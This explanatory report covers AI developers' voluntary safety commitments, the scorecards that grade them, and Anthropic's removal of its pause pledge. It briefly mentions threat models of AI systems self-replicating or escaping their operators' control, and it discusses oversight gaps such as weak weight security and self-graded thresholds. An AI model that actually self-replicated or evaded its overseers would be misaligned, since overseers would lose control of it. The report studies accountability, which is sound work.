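# The governance record of AI developers and whether it justifies concern about the field's institutions

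## What is a governance record, and what did AI developers promise?

A small number of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since 2018 these companies have made public promises about how they will test their models, what they will tell the public about them, and when they will hold a model back. Most of these promises are voluntary commitments, which carry no legal penalty if the company breaks them. A developer's governance record is what it has done about the safety, disclosure and oversight duties that it accepted or that a government imposed on it.

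In this report, a "developer" is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The main ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI staff and makes Claude; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which makes Gemini; Meta, which owns Facebook; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Microsoft, Amazon, the chip designer NVIDIA, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu have signed some of the same promises.

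Several kinds of institution watch these companies. Outside evaluators test their models or examine their practices. One of the best known is METR, a non-profit that measures what models can do on their own. Benchmark bodies such as Epoch AI and the ARC Prize Foundation run standard tests and publish the scores. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, grades the developers' safety practices. Governments have also built their own testing bodies. A growing number of countries set up AI safety institutes after a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and six months later ten countries and the EU agreed to link them in a network (the law firm Freshfields, *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, 2024). None of these bodies can order a developer to hold back a model, and evaluators need the developer's cooperation to test one before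 release.

### Why companies wrote their own rules

AI developers wrote their own safety rules partly because nobody else had written any. When the US government first asked for safety promises in 2023, companies agreed to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. That text described testing models for dangerous abilities as an open area of scientific inquiry, and most of the people doing that science worked for the companies. Companies intended the promises to last only until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. Federal regulation has been slow to arrive. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS that runs to June 2026, still lists a federal framework among the government's stated goals.

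Competition was another reason. A developer that delays a model for safety work bears all the losses from the delay, and its rivals may gain from it. If all developers follow the same rule, none falls behind by being careful. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (A News, 2026) reports that OpenAI made this argument on 30 November 2026. The company proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems, and cited what it had lost through its own pause in September as a reason for common standards.

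A less flattering explanation is that promises are less burdensome for developers than laws and may help keep strict laws from passing. CSIS found that the most demanding US state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. That pattern is consistent with this explanation, but legislators may also have copied industry practice because there was no other practice to copy. How much lobbying contributed is a separate question.

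### From the Charter to the White House

OpenAI published its Charter for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2018. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The company promised to use any influence it gained over AGI for the benefit of all, to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders, and to do the research needed to make AGI safe. It also promised, very unusually for a company, to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

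OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited this clause, together with a cap on shareholders' returns, as a way of aligning the company's incentives with a good outcome. The reasoning is sensible, since a company that expects to be tempted later can commit itself now. But the commitment is weak, because OpenAI decides whether a rival counts as value-aligned and estimates the rival's chances, and the Charter leaves the specifics to case-by-case agreements. It is hard to see how an outsider could show that the condition had been met. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman (2026) did not repeat the clause. He wrote instead that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems before going further, and he promised openness about when, how and why the company's principles change.

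AI developers made their first joint promises on 21 July 2023. *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments that day.

| Commitment | What the companies undertook to do |
|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Attack their own models, with help from outside experts, to find dangers such as help with weapons, cyberattacks or self-replication |
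| 2. Information sharing | Set up or join a forum for common safety standards and for news of emerging risks |
| 3. Security | Guard unreleased model weights (the numbers that training produces, with which anyone can run the model) against thieves and insiders |
| 4. Reporting of flaws | Offer bounties, contests or prizes to outsiders who report weaknesses |
| 5. Marking AI content | Develop watermarks or provenance data for AI-generated sound and images, and tools to detect them |
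| 6. Public reports | Publish each significant new model's capabilities, limitations and safety test results |
| 7. Research | Give priority to work on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy |
| 8. Beneficial uses | Support work on problems such as climate change and cancer |

These commitments differ a good deal in how easily anyone can check them. It is easy to check whether a developer has a bounty programme, but "prioritize research" describes only a direction of effort, so almost any research budget would satisfy it. The sixth commitment is among the easiest to check because it calls for a public document. Developers usually meet it by publishing a system card (some call it a "model card"), which reports a model's capabilities, tests and risks, alongside the model.

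The commitments cover less than their headings suggest. In the archived White House text, those that mention particular models apply only to generative models more powerful than the best one the company had already made. The reporting commitment applies to public releases, so it does not require a report while a developer uses a powerful model only inside the company, a practice known as internal deployment, even if that lasts for months.

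### Seoul and the safety frameworks

On 21 May 2024, the UK and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. These commitments are the promise that matters most for the rest of the record. Sixteen organisations signed at first, including all five main developers. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more had joined by 7 February 2025.

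*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in full by the policy archive AGORA, sets out a procedure for developers. A developer assesses a model's risks before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds, the levels of capability or risk at which severe harm would become intolerable unless the developer acts. It explains which safeguards will keep risk below each threshold and what it will do if a model reaches one. If no safeguard is good enough, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each signatory also promised to publish all this in a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

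On paper, these commitments go well beyond the White House list, which contains no condition under which a company must stop. Their weakness is that developers apply them to themselves. Each developer sets its own thresholds, with outside input "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead. The signatories accepted that it should be possible to tell whether a model has breached a threshold, but they did not name anybody to decide this. They may also withhold details that would raise risk or give away sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. Freshfields noted that some observers criticised the commitments for being voluntary, and answered that governments have long used voluntary commitments for new technologies and that this set drew in both Chinese and American companies. That answer is fair, since a binding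 treaty with the same membership was not on offer in May 2024, but wide membership mainly shows agreement on the wording. It is little evidence of what any signatory will do when keeping the commitments is against its interests.

A safety framework is a document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. These frameworks slightly predate the Seoul summit. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR introduced the idea in 2023 and the first company policy followed that September. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one. Most of the frameworks cover help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

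In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR examined, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then secure the model during development and put strong safeguards in place before deploying it. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or could carry out the whole engineering process without human help. At that level OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. Whether a model is judged to have reached a threshold depends a good deal on who interprets the test results and, for "High", on what they count as "meaningful" help.

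Frameworks also differ in what developers say they will do when safeguards are inadequate. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions for halting deployment but not development, although all three had promised in Seoul not to "develop or deploy" a model without adequate safeguards. The wording varies in strength. Meta wrote that it "will stop development" of a model with critical risks that it cannot mitigate, while xAI described procedures that it "may utilize". A promise to stop training or releasing a model when safeguards are inadequate is called a pause commitment, and at least one developer has changed or removed its own.

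Companies revise these documents often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from v1.0 in September 2023 to v3.4. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI announced a rewrite of its framework in August 2026, after its model Astra had come near the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. There are good reasons to revise, since the science is young and a framework from 2023 would be a poor guide today. But anyone judging a developer's conduct has to establish which version was in force at the time.

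Legislators have since begun to turn some of these promises into legal duties. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which METR quotes, requires large developers to publish their own safety frameworks and comply with them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to an April 2026 briefing published by Mondaq, also requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Signatories of the accompanying code of practice also agree to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached.

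### Institutional reliability and six outcomes

Institutional reliability is how likely an organisation is to do what it said it would when doing so requires a sacrifice and nobody can force it to. If keeping a promise requires no sacrifice, reliable and unreliable companies will both keep it. If a regulator can fine a company for missing a deadline, meeting the deadline mostly shows that the regulator is effective.

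Keeping a hard promise is better evidence of reliability than keeping an easy one, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a company is reliable. If reliable companies keep an easy promise 95% of the time and unreliable ones keep it 90% of the time, seeing the company keep it should raise your estimate to about 51%. If reliable companies keep a hard promise 80% of the time and unreliable ones keep it 20% of the time, seeing the company keep it should raise your estimate from 50% to 80%. So keeping one promise that required giving up a launch may be stronger evidence of reliability than keeping a long list of easy ones.

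A promise can have outcomes other than being kept or broken. Suppose a developer named Hartwell promises in January that an outside evaluator will have two weeks with each new model before release, and that Hartwell will publish the results on release day. Six outcomes are possible.

- *Kept*: the evaluator receives the model on 1 March, and Hartwell releases it on 15 March with the results.
- *Kept late*: the evaluator does its work on time, but Hartwell publishes the results on 20 April, by which time customers have used the model for five weeks without them.
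- *Reinterpreted*: Hartwell labels the model a "preview" and maintains that the promise only ever covered full releases, a distinction it had not mentioned in January.
- *Openly withdrawn*: in February Hartwell announces, with its reasons, that it will no longer give evaluators early access.
- *Broken*: Hartwell releases the model with no outside test and leaves the January promise on its website.
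- *Impossible to check*: the promise was for "appropriate external testing where feasible", and Hartwell reports that it did some, without naming the tester or the findings.

Vague commitments are common. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve companies' frameworks, found commitments so vague that it was hard to tell whether the companies had kept them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) likewise found that even the main developers' fuller frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clarity about who decides.

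Some cases are hard to classify. A change counts as an open withdrawal rather than a breach only if Hartwell announces it before the promise falls due. A withdrawal just before a release still denies the public what the promise was meant to provide, so it counts in favour of the company's candour and against its reliability. The Seoul signatories arguably left room for such withdrawals, since they agreed that their approaches might evolve as long as they explained the changes publicly. A fair test of a reinterpretation is whether an ordinary reader of the promise in January would have expected the exception. A promise whose condition never arises has no outcome, so a company that has never found a dangerous capability has not yet shown whether it would stop.

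### Reliability and stakes

Documents, dates and testimony can largely settle how reliable these institutions have been. How much their reliability matters depends on forecasts of what AI may become able to do. Someone who expects AI to level off soon could therefore conclude that developers have broken many promises and still regard this as an ordinary problem of corporate conduct, of the kind that consumer law handles. Someone who expects systems that can design weapons or escape their operators' control could find the same companies more reliable than most and still be alarmed, because a 5% chance of failure, which is tolerable when the result is a late report, is too high when the result is a catastrophe.

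It is therefore a mistake to infer bad conduct from high stakes, or low stakes from good conduct. The two questions are related in one way, though. As models become more valuable, a developer gives up more by holding one back, so a company that kept its promises when it had little to lose may find later ones harder to keep.

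## How much of what they signed have developers done?

Eight more companies joined the seven original signatories of the White House commitments in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked all sixteen companies' own public documents for evidence that they had done what they promised. On average, they found evidence for 53% of what a company had promised. OpenAI had the highest score, at 83%, and Apple the lowest, at 13%.

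### What the White House scores measure

The eight commitments are too loosely worded to score directly, so Wang and colleagues split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. The commitment on reporting flaws, for example, became two indicators, one on whether a company offers bounties or prizes to people who find weaknesses in its AI systems and one on whether its existing bug-bounty programme covers those systems. The researchers used only what each company had published by 31 December 2024, not leaks, press reports or outside analysis. Two of them independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Two people guessing at random would have agreed on about half, so the scores involve a good deal of judgement. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague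 wording.

A mean of 53% is about 16 of the 30 indicators. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average is 17% in the study's summary and 23% in its results. The two figures differ because of how the study scores Palantir, which sells data-analysis software. The detailed tables give Palantir full marks on weight security by default because it does not build frontier models, but the summary counts it among eleven companies with zero. On either figure, the average company satisfies well under one of the three weight-security indicators. It satisfies a little over 15 of the other 27, or 57%.

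The four indicators on marking AI-generated content raise the average instead. Companies averaged 92% on them, but eight of the sixteen made no models that produce sound or images, and most of those eight got the points automatically. Anthropic received credit for all four indicators this way. Without the weight-security and content-marking indicators, the mean is just over 50%, so the overall mean does not depend much on either set.

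A more important limitation is that a company scores zero whenever the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reports, required companies to publish anything about what they had done. A company could have met the other seven without publishing evidence and still scored badly. It might even have had a good reason not to publish details of how it protected its model weights, since those details would help a thief. So the study measures demonstrated compliance, which may be well below actual compliance.

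We can't treat the scores as a minimum either. Companies got credit for promises that did not apply to them, and for helpful steps that other parts of their business undercut. Meta, for instance, earned the point on protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child abuse material. The researchers also searched for anything a company had done since the start of 2023, six months before the first companies signed. Some of the credited work may therefore not have resulted from the promises.

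The public-reporting commitment avoids much of this difficulty, because a company that stays silent has not done what it promised. Companies averaged 64% on it. All sixteen described what their models can do, which also helps to sell the models. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) published safety evaluations that met the study's standard. NVIDIA reported safety tests but got no point because none covered chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Some of the eleven companies that fell short could reply that their models were never powerful enough for the commitment to cover them. That defence is reasonable for a company like Palantir, but weaker for one that signed as a leading developer and promoted its flagship model as one of the best available.

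The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had the highest scores, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. Membership may help companies keep their promises, since the Forum publishes guidance and gives members a channel for sharing information about risks, which was one of the indicators. But its members are also the biggest developers, with the most staff to write documents and the most models covered by the promises. I don't think the study can separate these explanations.

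### Who met the Seoul deadline

One of the Seoul commitments, to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025, is easier to check. The news service MLex (2025) reported that four more companies joined the original sixteen signatories on 7 February, days before the summit: NVIDIA, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* is a running list of which developers have published frameworks. The March 2025 version, from a month after the deadline, listed seven of the twenty signatories as having no framework. It put IBM and Samsung in a separate category because IBM had only summarised its existing practices and Samsung's document covered AI that runs on devices such as phones. The other eleven had published frameworks, although xAI's was still a draft.

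Three of the seven companies that had published nothing (NVIDIA, MiniMax and 01.AI) had signed only in February, so they had had almost no time. The other four (Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, Mistral and Zhipu) had had nearly nine months. By December 2025 NVIDIA had published a framework, keeping its promise late, but METR still listed the other six as signatories that had not published. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected evidence until 3 June 2026, found that Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had no framework, almost sixteen months after the deadline. Being a few weeks late is a minor failing, but after that long it is fair to call the promise broken.

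The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, applied a stricter test. Nine days after its tracker's deadline passed, it announced that most of the original sixteen had not fully kept the promise, including Mistral, Meta and xAI. Meta had a framework by then, and METR counts it, but METR records only whether a document exists. The Midas Project asked whether each company had done everything the commitments describe. That question is more important, since the signatories promised thresholds and safeguards as well as a document, but the answer is much more open to dispute because the commitments leave so much to each company's judgement.

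### What the frameworks contain

Researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, have graded AI companies' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* covers the twelve companies that had published one and uses 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, what it does about them, and who is in charge.

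One criterion is whether the framework sets out the greatest risk the company will accept in each area. A company could meet it by setting a maximum number of deaths from biological weapons and a maximum financial loss from cyberattacks, or by describing a scenario. A framework that omits this gets 0%, one that covers it moderately well but with important gaps gets 50%, and an exemplary one gets 100%. Writing "we may consider" instead of "we will" lowers a company's score.

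The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. No company reached 50% in any of the four groups. All twelve scored between 0 and 10% on having a process to discover previously unidentified kinds of risk, and none published estimates of how likely or how severe its risk scenarios are.

SaferAI's ratings grade what companies have written down, although the headline of Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) treated an earlier round as a verdict on what companies do. A developer with careful staff but a thin document would score worse than one with a fine document that everybody ignores. The benchmark is also deliberately demanding. Nuclear engineers have had decades to develop their methods, and no company promised in Seoul to match them. A score of 18% therefore does not show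 what share of its promises a company has kept.

I think the study's more telling figure is 54%, the score a company would get by taking the best existing provision on each criterion from any of the twelve frameworks. The median score was 18%. At least one company has already put each of those provisions in writing, so it is hard to call them unworkable. The field's youth may well explain why even the combined provisions fall short of 100%, but it is hard to blame for the gap between 18% and 54%. The gap is widest in the criteria on who is in charge, where the median company scored 20% and a company with all the best provisions would score 75%. Developers have the weakest excuse here, because assigning responsibility for a risk does not depend on unsolved science.

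The study has some problems. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this, but an outside grader would have been better placed to grade that framework. The scores also go out of date quickly. The study graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and METR lists five later versions.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute looks more broadly at how responsibly each company behaves, whatever it has or hasn't promised. Its July 2026 Index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: testing for dangerous abilities, harm already done, safety frameworks, plans for AI that humans might be unable to control ("existential safety"), internal governance, and openness. The institute gathered public evidence, sent each company a survey, and passed the results to seven outside experts. They gave letter grades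 for each area on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F 0. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area and then averaged the six areas.

| Company | Score | Grade, July 2026 | Grade, Winter 2025 | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | Yes |
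| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | No |

Some of the changes since winter are too small to support any conclusion. OpenAI appears to have dropped from C+ to C, but its score of 2.28 is only 0.02 below the value of a C+, and the institute still gives it a C+ in one place in its text. The editions are also not quite comparable, because the panel has changed slightly and the new edition adds indicators on serious incidents and military use. xAI's fall from a D to an F is larger. Reviewers criticised the company over reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexual images of children and to undress people in photographs, and over large gaps in its safety tests.

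A sceptic could say that a campaigning institute chose a panel bound to be severe. One reviewer, the computer scientist David Krueger, initiated a well-known public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and another, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that lobbies for AI regulation. The panel comes from universities and non-profits and includes nobody from a developer. One indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, though a company can reject that policy and still run a careful laboratory.

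Reviewers' views about the future should have the most influence on the existential safety grades, so we can test how much those views matter by removing that area. Anthropic got a D+ there, worth about 1.3, and its average over the other five areas is roughly 2.9, which would be a B-. OpenAI's average rises to about 2.5 and Google DeepMind's to about 2.2. Meta failed existential safety, and its average rises to about 1.6. All four score higher, but their order stays the same and none comes close to an A. A reader who thinks the risk of losing control of AI is exaggerated therefore has reason to discount how low the grades are, but much less reason to discount the ranking.

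The reviewers also decided for themselves how much each indicator should count within an area. This has some merit, because a fixed formula would let a company collect points for trivial things. But not every reviewer graded every area, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a C means that every reviewer gave a C or that an A and an F averaged out. The institute could easily publish the spread of grades, which would make the Index much more useful.

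The survey introduces a different bias, which favors the companies that answered it. They could fill gaps in the public evidence, as Meta and Google DeepMind did with details of their whistleblowing policies, and answering is itself one of the 37 indicators. The four companies that did not answer have the four lowest scores. The survey probably explains only part of this gap, since Z.ai answered and scored 0.88, only 0.01 more than Alibaba Cloud, which did not. Some companies may also have skipped the survey because they had little to report.

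Mistral's release of open weights does not fully explain its last place in the Index. Anyone can download and alter many of its models, and parts of the Index put companies that allow this at a disadvantage. One indicator scores developers on preventing users from removing a model's safeguards by further training, which is close to impossible once the weights are public. But reviewers also marked Mistral down for having no safety framework, for poor results on safety benchmarks, and for leaders who play down the most serious risks, all of which it could fix while still releasing open weights. Z.ai also releases open models and received more than twice Mistral's score.

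### Where the scorecards agree

Four developers appear in all three sets of scores.

| Developer | White House promises, evidence to end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Content of safety framework, 2025 (SaferAI's researchers) | Overall conduct, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (as Google) | 20% | 2.01 |
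| Meta | 67% | 21% | 1.32 |

Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places in every ranking. They differ by a single indicator out of 30 in the White House study and one percentage point in the framework study, so neither result gives much reason to prefer one company over the other. xAI, which never signed the White House commitments, is near the bottom of both rankings that include it, scoring 16% for its framework.

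The agreement between the three rankings is weaker evidence than it appears, because the graders often read the same documents. All three rankings rely mainly on what companies publish, which favours companies that publish a lot. The Future of Life Institute also used SaferAI's indicators and much of SaferAI's evidence to grade safety frameworks, although the institute's own reviewers did the grading. If SaferAI's researchers overlooked something, the institute's reviewers may well have overlooked it too.

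Graders disagree most clearly over Google DeepMind and Meta. An early scorecard by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge gave Google DeepMind 75% on safety policies and Meta 48%. The Index also ranks Google DeepMind higher, even on safety frameworks alone, where it gets a C and Meta a C-. SaferAI's researchers put Meta one point ahead. They explain that Meta's framework describes in detail how a catastrophe might happen, while Google DeepMind's contains more phrases that let the company decide later. Other graders gave credit for published research and system cards, which the framework study deliberately left out. I agree with SaferAI's researchers on what the two companies have bound themselves to do, and with the Index on which company does more safety work.

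The assessments differ even more in their scores than in their rankings. OpenAI has 83%, 33% and a C, and all three can be right, because it could show that it had done most of what the vague White House text asked for, and its framework is better than most of its competitors' but weak by the standards of a nuclear power station. Quoting just one of these results as "OpenAI's safety score" is misleading, whether the aim is to praise the company or to condemn it.

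### What outsiders cannot see

No scorecard measures how well developers protect their models from theft. This is a serious gap, since anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. Wang and colleagues found almost nothing about this protection in public documents, and the Future of Life Institute left spending on weight security out of its grades because companies rarely disclose it. The institute also acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are true.

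The graders have a similar problem with the frameworks. xAI promised in its framework to share the results of its safety evaluations, then released its model Grok 4 without a model card. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports this but could not count it, because the study graded only the text. It also notes that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks when it came out in July 2025, and the final framework, published that August, no longer included them. The timing looks bad, but it does not prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4. None of these graders had access to the internal records needed to find out.

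A high score on the scorecards also mostly reflects promises that are easy to keep. A large company can set up a bounty programme, join an industry forum or publish a list of prohibited uses without delaying any product. A pledge to pause is harder to keep, and the Index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped theirs.

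## What happened to promises that became costly to keep?

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) made an unusually plain commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outran its ability to make them safe. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with one that contains no general promise to pause. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already made their own commitments depend partly on what competitors do.

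### Anthropic's policy, version by version

In the 2023 policy, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. Claude 2, its model at the time, was at ASL-2. A model would need ASL-3 safeguards if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to test for these abilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods). It designed the tests to trigger while a model was still some way short of being dangerous. If a model triggered them before the ASL-3 safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training until the safeguards were in place.

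Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, a promise outsiders have no way to check. It wrote in a footnote that just because other companies' language models pose a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It allowed itself to loosen the rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic told the British government that the pause commitment was perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

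In version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024), Anthropic still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But it added that if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, on the grounds that doing so would add little to the risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government to regulate. This exception went against the 2023 footnote, yet Anthropic did not include it in the changelog's list of the most notable changes in version 2.0.

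Anthropic made other changes as its models approached ASL-3. In 2023 it had promised to define tests for ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model. It dropped that promise in March 2025, explaining that dangerous abilities do not fall into neat levels, although it added some higher thresholds in the same version of its policy. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who might steal a model. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards the same month.

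Anthropic published both changes with its reasons, so they count as open withdrawals. It said it changed the security standard because people seeking help with biological weapons were more likely to trick a model into helping than to steal it. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite of the policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that stopping the insiders covered by the original standard would have been unrealistic in the time the company had. Anthropic withdrew that standard shortly before it would have applied, which suggests that the company would not have met it.

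Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it has moved the strict conditions for going ahead into the recommendations. It writes in version 3.1 (2026) that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In place of the old requirements, it publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists safety goals that are "not hard commitments", and a Risk Report every three to six months on how dangerous its models are.

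| Version | On going ahead without adequate safeguards | On competitors |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | "we commit to pause the scaling" | Their dangerous models are no excuse; exception for an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | "a public commitment not to train or deploy" | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
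| 3.0 and 3.1 (February and April 2026) | "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" | Anthropic promises to delay only in two situations, and only for "highly capable" models |

Anthropic's surviving promises to delay are in an appendix about competitors, and they apply to "highly capable" models. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it accompanies a doubling in the speed of AI progress that automated research plausibly caused. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it promises to delay its own until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, it promises to delay until it matches their safety measures.

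Anthropic does not promise to delay if it is in a close race with even one careless competitor. It also does not promise to delay for a model that could help design a new biological weapon but could not replace Anthropic's researchers. In April 2026 it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it had always been free to do that.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Karnofsky adds that a lone pause could backfire today, because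 he expects it would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit. He also thinks a company in the lead has more credibility when it proposes that everyone slow down.

This is plausible but does not fully explain the change. Version 2.0 already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a reckless rival reached dangerous capabilities first. Version 3.0 lets Anthropic be the first to reach them, provided the race is close. Anthropic also acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

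The company's thresholds explain more, since Anthropic (2026) reports that they proved far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing does not show that the risk is high, and a proper laboratory trial takes so long that more powerful models are available by the time it ends. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule the danger out. More than nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence that the danger was real.

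With ASL-3, Anthropic could respond to this uncertainty with caution because the safeguards were manageable. It built filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and Karnofsky believes it would not have made its models so hard to trick without the policy. People generally understood the next levels, however, to require protection against government-backed thieves, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection in time without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down almost as much. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which judged the highest of its own security standards "currently not possible".

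Karnofsky also says that the old policy distorted Anthropic's view of its own models. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to stop, so staff felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the model hadn't. He does not think they made unreasonable decisions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, describes the same incentive.

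This argument is persuasive but uncomfortable for Anthropic, because it implies that the people judging whether a model was dangerous knew that one answer would badly hurt their employer. Anthropic responded by removing the consequence. It could instead have let somebody else make the judgement. The new policy goes part of the way towards that, requiring an outside review only if a model is highly capable and Anthropic has cut important information from the public Risk Report. Karnofsky explains that suitable reviewers are hard to find, partly because many Anthropic employees have friends at the non-profits that could do the job, or might donate to them.

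Karnofsky works for Anthropic and is married to its president, so he is not a neutral source. Still, much of what he admits is unflattering to the company, which makes his account more credible.

### Are only statements of intent left?

The most detailed criticism comes from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thanks Anthropic for announcing the change before it needed to use it, and he accepts that a company should not pause merely because it once said it would. But he objects that people relied on the promise. He argues that if Anthropic can drop this promise when it becomes inconvenient, it can drop the new ones too, so "there are no commitments, only statements of intent". He also expects other developers to be less willing to make sacrifices of their own now that Anthropic has endorsed the logic of a race.

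Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic no longer promises to hold back a model in a close race, but he overstates his case a little. Anthropic has promised regular Risk Reports, and anyone can check whether they appear. It has also promised that its board must approve any decision to go ahead that rests largely on the dangers rivals already pose.

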